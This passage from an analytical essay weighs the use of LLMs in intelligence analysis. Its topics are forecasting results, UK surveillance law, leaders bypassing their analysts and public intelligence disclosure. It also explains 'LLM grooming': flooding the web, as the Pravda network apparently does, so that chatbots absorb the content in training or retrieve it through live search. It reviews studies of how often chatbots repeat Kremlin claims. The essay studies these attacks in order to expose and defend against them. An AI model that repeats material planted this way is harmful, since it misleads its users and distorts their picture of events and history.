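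The summer lead was far too small to be statistically significant. If the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93 per cent of the time. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, based on a separate test against people with outstanding forecasting records.

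The best people still did very well. Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot and that professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

Dylan and his co-authors warned that an LLM's answer may change with the exact phrasing of the question, which makes it hard to reproduce. In Wilson's figures for the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so it clearly matters which bots an organisation uses. The contest can't separate the effect of wording from that of the underlying model, but an analyst can test the effect of wording by asking the same question in ten ways and seeing how far the answers differ.

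Metaculus forecasters answer questions that somebody else has written, mostly from public information, and nobody has much reason to deceive them. Intelligence analysts have to come up with the questions themselves, and Northland may have planted some of their evidence. So the results do not prove that a bot could replace the Northland desk, but they do weaken the assumption that human understanding gives an analyst an advantage in estimating probabilities. An agency that lets analysts overrule a model should record both forecasts, because the analysts' changes may make the forecasts less accurate.

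Accountability is another reason to use AI as a co-pilot, and it still applies as AI gets better at forecasting. If ministers evacuate British citizens from Southland because of an assessment, somebody has to explain the judgement and answer for it if it was wrong.

Dylan and his co-authors also warned against using LLMs to cut staff. They argued that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American intelligence neglected its human intelligence skills in favour of high technology. They admitted that the analogy was imprecise, and the official inquiry into the attacks also blamed poor sharing of information and a lack of imagination. But an agency can lose expertise quickly and needs years to rebuild it. Junior analysts learn their subject partly by writing the timelines and first drafts that an LLM would take over. If they stop doing this work, the agency may later lack people who know enough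 to check the model. Dylan and his co-authors therefore wanted more spending on analysts and their training alongside the technology.

### The Investigatory Powers Act

British law creates a further difficulty. In July 2023 Lord Anderson, a barrister who has reviewed surveillance law for the government, told the House of Lords that everybody was using openly available datasets to train LLMs, but that the intelligence agencies were "uniquely constrained" by Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Dylan and his co-authors quoted Anderson's view that the constraints made it harder for the agencies to act quickly, work with companies and recruit data scientists.

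Part 7 covers bulk personal datasets, which contain information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to an agency. An agency can keep one only with a warrant from a minister and the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees these powers. In 2023 the same rule applied to personal data that anyone could download.

The law has since changed. Anderson's *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) endorsed a lighter regime for datasets in which people have a low or no expectation of privacy, and Parliament created it in 2024 as Part 7A of the Act. The government published a code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), that June. Agencies can seek authorisation for a single dataset or for a whole category, and Judicial Commissioners still have a role. The complaint that Dylan and his co-authors repeated is therefore much weaker for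 public material, though more private datasets remain under Part 7.

When the amendments became law in April 2024, Biometric Update reported that 26 organisations, including the civil liberties groups Privacy International and Liberty, had said the amendments weakened safeguards. In its 2026 findings, Privacy International still identified "significant gaps" in the Act. It argues that AI systems undermine rules written for older technology because they can learn and retain vast amounts of information and their reasoning is opaque. For example, an agency might delete a dataset on time but keep a model trained on it that could still reproduce parts of the data.

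Both complaints can be right because they concern different stages. Anderson objected to how hard it was for agencies to obtain and keep ordinary public data, while Privacy International is concerned with what AI can do with data afterwards. The 2024 amendments dealt mainly with Anderson's complaint and may have made Privacy International's more pressing, since agencies can now hold more material for AI to analyse.

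Privacy International also wants the law to prohibit some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. A co-pilot could remain lawful under such a ban as long as the analyst really makes the decision, but an analyst who approves two hundred of a model's suggestions an hour would be hard to distinguish from an automated system.

### Leaders who bypass their analysts

Dylan and his co-authors were also concerned about the people who read assessments. They wanted officials to brief leaders on the limits of LLMs, especially those who are enthusiastic about technology and contemptuous of the civil service. Such leaders might find it convenient to ask a chatbot instead of the analysts.

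Their example was the Office of Special Plans (OSP), which operated in the Pentagon under Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Critics accused it of selecting reports that supported the case for war and passing them to leaders without the usual review. Dylan and his co-authors joked that an AI version would inevitably be called "ChatOSP".

The original needed an office full of people, but a minister's adviser with an LLM and access to raw reports could now do much the same in an afternoon. If he believes Northland is bluffing, he can ask for the strongest case that it is and get four persuasive pages that cite only genuine reports. An analyst might ask for the same document as a red-team assessment, but she would compare it with the evidence on the other side before anything reached the minister.

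Leaders can undermine intelligence assessment without any AI. *The autocrat's intelligence paradox* (Dylan, Gioe and Grossfeld, 2023) examines Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022. Putin had served in the KGB and briefly run its main successor, the FSB, so he knew intelligence work better than almost any other head of state. Yet a catastrophic intelligence failure came before and during the invasion. Dylan and colleagues hold Putin responsible because he ran a system that had little capacity to give him dispassionate assessments. They regard this as typical of autocrats, who depend heavily on their intelligence services but often struggle to use them for foreign policy.

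Dylan has since found a related problem in the United States. *The Loyalty Trap* (Dylan, 2026) accuses the Trump administration of undermining the agencies' role of telling the president unwelcome things by punishing those who do. One example is a general who lost his job after his agency's report on the damage to Iran's nuclear sites angered Trump. Dylan's September 2026 article with Grossfeld, *Trump and the Undermining of US Intelligence Power*, covers the same subject.

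Politicisation, or bending assessments to suit leaders, can also involve bypassing the analysts. Julia Curlee, who used to brief the US vice president for the CIA, wrote in Lawfare in July 2026 that the White House had declassified selected raw reports to support claims of election interference. The agencies' finished analysis did not support those claims. An LLM would make it easier to find such reports and assemble them into a convincing paper.

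LLMs could also help honest analysts by writing unwelcome assessments that an official afraid for their career would avoid. But the leader's staff may choose the model, write its instructions and decide which reports it is given. If they dislike the answer, they can reword the question and ask again without having to fire an analyst.

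## Open sources, published secrets and attempts to corrupt language models

Leaders sometimes publish intelligence to get round their analysts, but before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments published what their analysts believed, and the analysts were right. Dylan and Maguire (2022) examined that campaign in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*. They connected it with another change in state secrecy: outsiders can now discover much that only intelligence agencies used to know.

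### What outsiders can find

In 1962 the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson showed the United Nations U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Sixty years later, anyone could buy satellite images of Russian forces gathering around Ukraine, and local people were posting phone and dashcam videos of the convoys. An investigator can check where someone filmed a video by matching its buildings and road signs to a satellite image. Bellingcat, a group that specialises in such work, had already used open sources to show Russia's complicity in shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014.

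Dylan and Maguire argue that open-source investigators put pressure on governments to publish. Officials may want to correct fragmentary information that is confusing or easy to distort, or they may fear embarrassment if a journalist reveals what they withheld. Investigators can also help governments, as when Britain relied on Bellingcat's findings in accusing Moscow of trying to kill the defector Sergei Skripal in 2018. When Russian propagandists released forged evidence against Ukraine in early 2022, open-source analysts exposed it quickly and needed little help from intelligence agencies.

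Pictures of tanks reveal less about a leader's plans than about his forces. Five days after the invasion of Ukraine, Dylan (2022) wrote in *How has public intelligence transformed the way this war has been reported?* that Putin's next moves were far harder to estimate than the size of an armoured column. French intelligence knew about the build-up but still assumed Russia was bluffing. General Eric Vidaud, the head of French military intelligence, lost his job over the mistake.

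### The warnings about Ukraine

The warnings began in November 2021, when William Burns, the director of the CIA, flew to Moscow to tell Putin privately what Washington knew. Two weeks later Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO. In public, American and British officials relied at first on open sources and less sensitive satellite images. In January and February 2022 they warned more specifically that Russia planned to install a puppet government in Kyiv and to stage a provocation as an excuse for war. Dylan and Maguire think these later warnings probably drew on more sensitive intelligence.

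In late 2021, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged an invasion "highly likely", and officials then started vetting secret reports for release. From February, a new Government Information Cell managed the process, countered Russian claims and sent out material in languages including Russian and Mandarin. One British insider said highly classified material could be on his desk one day and in public the next. Most releases gave conclusions without the evidence.

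After the invasion, Defence Intelligence posted daily social media updates on Russia's progress, often using the probability terms of British assessments. Ukraine and Germany released intercepted Russian military communications to show poor morale and war crimes.

Dylan and Maguire list five reasons for using intelligence in this way. A government may want to justify its own actions, win over allies, prepare people for a threat or expose an opponent, or outsiders may force it to. Exposing Russia was the main purpose here. The most ambitious hope was that exposure would deter the invasion, but it did not. The governments did better at depriving Russia of a believable excuse, because Russia kept doing what they had predicted.

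The effect on allies is harder to judge. In December the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, wanted a new start with Moscow. By mid-February, when disclosures had become almost daily, he was warning of serious consequences. But he was also receiving private intelligence and watching the Russian army grow, so the public releases may have contributed little. He refused to threaten the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline in public until Russia recognised Ukraine's breakaway provinces.

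Dylan and Maguire call the campaign "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", because states have long used intelligence to influence outsiders. Its scale and its timing, before the event, were new.

### The costs of publishing

The oldest danger is losing the source. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify a police raid on the Soviet trade mission. Moscow changed its codes, and for two decades British codebreakers could read much less of its most secret diplomatic traffic. Disclosure can also endanger agents. Aimen Dean, a British agent inside al-Qaeda, had to stop spying after someone in Washington briefed a journalist about him.

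A government can avoid this by publishing only what is available from open sources, but then people may ask why they should trust its account more than any other press release. Withholding the evidence also causes doubt. When US State Department spokesman Ned Price described an alleged Russian plan to fake a pretext for war, Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked where the declassified information was. "I just delivered it," Price said. Lee answered that Price had only made allegations.

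A successful warning can look like a mistake. In 1961 Britain sent troops to Kuwait because it expected an Iraqi attack, and no attack came. The troops may have deterred Iraq, or the intelligence may have been wrong, and the public had no way to tell which.

Publishing intelligence also threatens the independence of the people who write it. Ministers who want to persuade voters prefer "Russia will attack" to "an attack is highly likely", and may press officials to remove the doubt, as happened with intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Publication can also make a crisis worse, because a leader may find it humiliating to drop plans that have become public. President Truman kept quiet about Soviet pilots in the Korean War partly to avoid this kind of escalation.

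Dylan and Maguire still broadly welcome the practice, provided that governments protect their sources and the integrity of analysis. Later in 2022, they noted in *Why are governments sharing intelligence on the Ukraine war with the public* that the heads of Defence Intelligence and GCHQ had reflected publicly on the campaign without addressing its risks.

### From a propaganda site to a chatbot's answer

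In their *Survival* article, Dylan and Maguire also warned that an opponent can contaminate public information even more easily than secret sources. In *Revisionist future*, Dylan and Grossfeld apply this concern to LLMs and history, connecting Russia's efforts to corrupt the models with the "politics of eternity" and the distortion of collective memory, a society's shared account of its past.

The historian Timothy Snyder coined that phrase for a politics in which the nation is always the innocent victim of the same returning enemies. Citizens who believe this have little reason to expect progress or to judge their government by it. Putin's July 2021 essay on Ukraine is a good example. Kamińska and Klynina (2026) recount in *Friend or Foe?* how he argued that Russians and Ukrainians are one people and that foreign powers invented the difference, first the Austrian and German empires, then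 the Bolsheviks, then the West. His army made the essay required reading for commanders before the invasion.

People used to learn such stories from schools, museums and television. If they now ask a chatbot instead, a state that can influence its answers can influence what they remember.

Suppose Northland wants the world to believe that Southland's border province voted to join it in 1911, though no such vote took place. It sets up two hundred news sites in forty languages, and a program copies the story to all of them. The story can then reach a chatbot in two ways:

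- Through training data. A developer's software collects the pages along with the rest of the web. Training on thousands of passages about the vote makes the model more likely to mention it later. The developer cannot easily remove the claim afterwards, but can filter out the sites beforehand.
- Through live search. The chatbot looks up a user's question, retrieves several pages and writes its answer from them. If most of those pages are Northland's, the answer may be too. As Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, points out, this works immediately and without changing the model at all.

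Both are forms of LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk so that language models absorb or repeat it. Some researchers use the term only for attempts to influence training data.

The main suspected attempt to corrupt language models is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts. According to Re: Russia, a site that analyses Russian politics, the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year across 182 domains and subdomains. The sites have only about 1,000 unique visitors a month, no search function and menus that barely work. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, inferred from their design that they were meant for software, but they may work badly simply because they were built cheaply. Researchers also found 1,907 links to the network on Wikipedia, which many developers use to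 train language models.

Developers can defend their models by filtering the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers excluded the Pravda network and other EU-sanctioned sites. But the network keeps adding domains, so a list of banned sites soon goes out of date.

### How often chatbots repeat Russian claims

LLM grooming became famous through a figure from NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites. In March 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. NewsGuard put 15 claims to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed some truth in the claim, and as a request for supporting information. Of the 450 responses, 56 linked to Pravda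 sites.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a month later. They put each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) linked to Pravda sites. Only four of those 34 used the links to support disinformation.

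Alyukov and colleagues blamed the Pravda links on "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Three of their prompts concerned famous falsehoods that the press had widely debunked, and ten concerned obscure details. All 34 responses with Pravda links came from the obscure prompts. If the subject had made no difference, about eight would have come from the prompts about famous falsehoods. They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, publishing too little of its method and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

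Their result is good evidence against the claim that Russia has changed what these models have generally learned about the war, but weaker evidence against manipulation through live search. A flood of articles would work best in a data void, which a state can create by inventing a story that nobody else has covered. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could exploit such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does so deliberately, because it translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind. A network that copies everything will still fill some gaps unintentionally. The study's 416 responses also came from only 13 questions, so different questions might have changed the percentages considerably.

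Other researchers have found that chatbots often cite Russia's ordinary state media, which can appear in their answers without grooming. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots in five languages for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18 per cent of 300 responses, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The rate was 11 per cent for neutral questions and 24 per cent for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

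A further explanation is that good reporting exists but chatbots can't read it. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from a Washington think tank with hawkish views on Russia, found Pravda or TASS, the Russian state news agency, among the citations for 20 per cent of neutral questions about the war. FDD points out that many Western newspapers charge for access or block AI companies' software, while state media are free. A reader with a newspaper subscription would find no void there. (FDD's headline figure of 57 per cent covers several conflicts and counts outlets such as Al Jazeera, so it does not measure Russian influence.)

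The problem persisted in 2026. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports NewsGuard's April test of the free version of Anthropic's Claude. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to typical users, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in 4 per cent of answers. If that rate still held and the answers were independent, the chance of three or more such citations in 20 answers would be about 4 per cent. But the 20 prompts covered only ten claims, and NewsGuard may have picked harder ones than before.

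Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics, suggested to NewsGuard that publicity about the network might be to blame. Articles that expose Pravda sites also link to them, and search engines treat links as a sign of importance.

In July, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported on a larger test by the British think tank Demos. Its researchers took 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, and questioned five companies' models about them in English, French and German. About 17 per cent of the 3,000 responses treated the claims as legitimate or endorsed them, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked them in some way. The claims were lurid and obscure, so this was largely another test of data voids. OpenAI replied that Demos had used a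 model that was only available to developers and had since been retired.

These studies show that chatbots sometimes repeat Kremlin material, especially when users ask about an obscure claim or request support for it. They do not show how often ordinary users see this material. They also do not show that it comes from training data, because a chatbot with web access can find it online. Researchers could distinguish training data from web search as the source by asking the same questions with search on and off.

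### Whether this changes collective memory

Most of these tests covered recent news, but Dylan and Grossfeld are also concerned with history. Kamińska and Klynina came closer to testing the pair's claim. They tested Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and three versions that other developers had trained further, two for Ukrainian users and one for Russian users. They questioned all four in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten disputed subjects, including Crimea, the "one people" thesis and the killings at Bucha.

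The Russian version rejected Russian disinformation most strongly, and a Ukrainian version resisted it least when the questions were in Russian. The language and form of the question mattered more than the community for which developers had built the model. A test of four small models cannot settle the matter, but the result suggests that Russia can't count on a model to repeat its version of history just because the model was trained on a lot of Russian text.

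A simpler way to get a distorted history from a model is to ask for it. In *Preserving Historical Truth*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues collected 500 contested events from 45 countries, each with a factual and a revisionist account, and tested models with 11 kinds of prompt. Every model produced much more revisionism when the user requested the revisionist version. This helps propagandists who want to write large numbers of articles, but individuals who ask for a false history probably believe it already.

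Collective memory also changes slowly. To show that chatbots had altered it, researchers would have to track people's beliefs over years and separate the chatbots' influence from that of schools, families and television. Dylan and Grossfeld's claim is therefore better read as a warning than as a finding. The warning may matter most for the present war, because Moscow is already trying to control how people will remember it, as PONARS Eurasia's *Putin's Home Front* explains.

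### Checking where open material comes from

One inference from these works taken together is that intelligence agencies need to spend more effort finding out where open material comes from, because it has become both more useful to analysts and easier for opponents to contaminate.

Suppose the analyst on the Northland desk thinks a border road is equally likely to be open or closed. Three news sites report that it is closed, and she considers each report three times as likely to appear if the road is closed than if it is open. If the reports are independent, the odds that it is closed rise to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent. If two sites copied the third, she has only one report, and the probability is 75 per cent. If Northland planted the story and would have done so whether the road was open or closed, the probability stays at 50 per cent. A chatbot that summarises all three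 reports as "multiple sources" leaves out the information she needs to distinguish these cases.

She can look for the earliest version of the story, compare it with a new satellite image, and check whether a secret source supports it. These checks take time, which may be shortest when she needs it most. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* identifies breaking news as a weak spot for chatbots, because new material does not yet have the signs that would mark it as unreliable.

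An analyst's own government can also mislead her by accident. If newspapers repeat a British intelligence update about a road closure and a chatbot then cites those newspapers, she may mistake her colleagues' judgement for new evidence.
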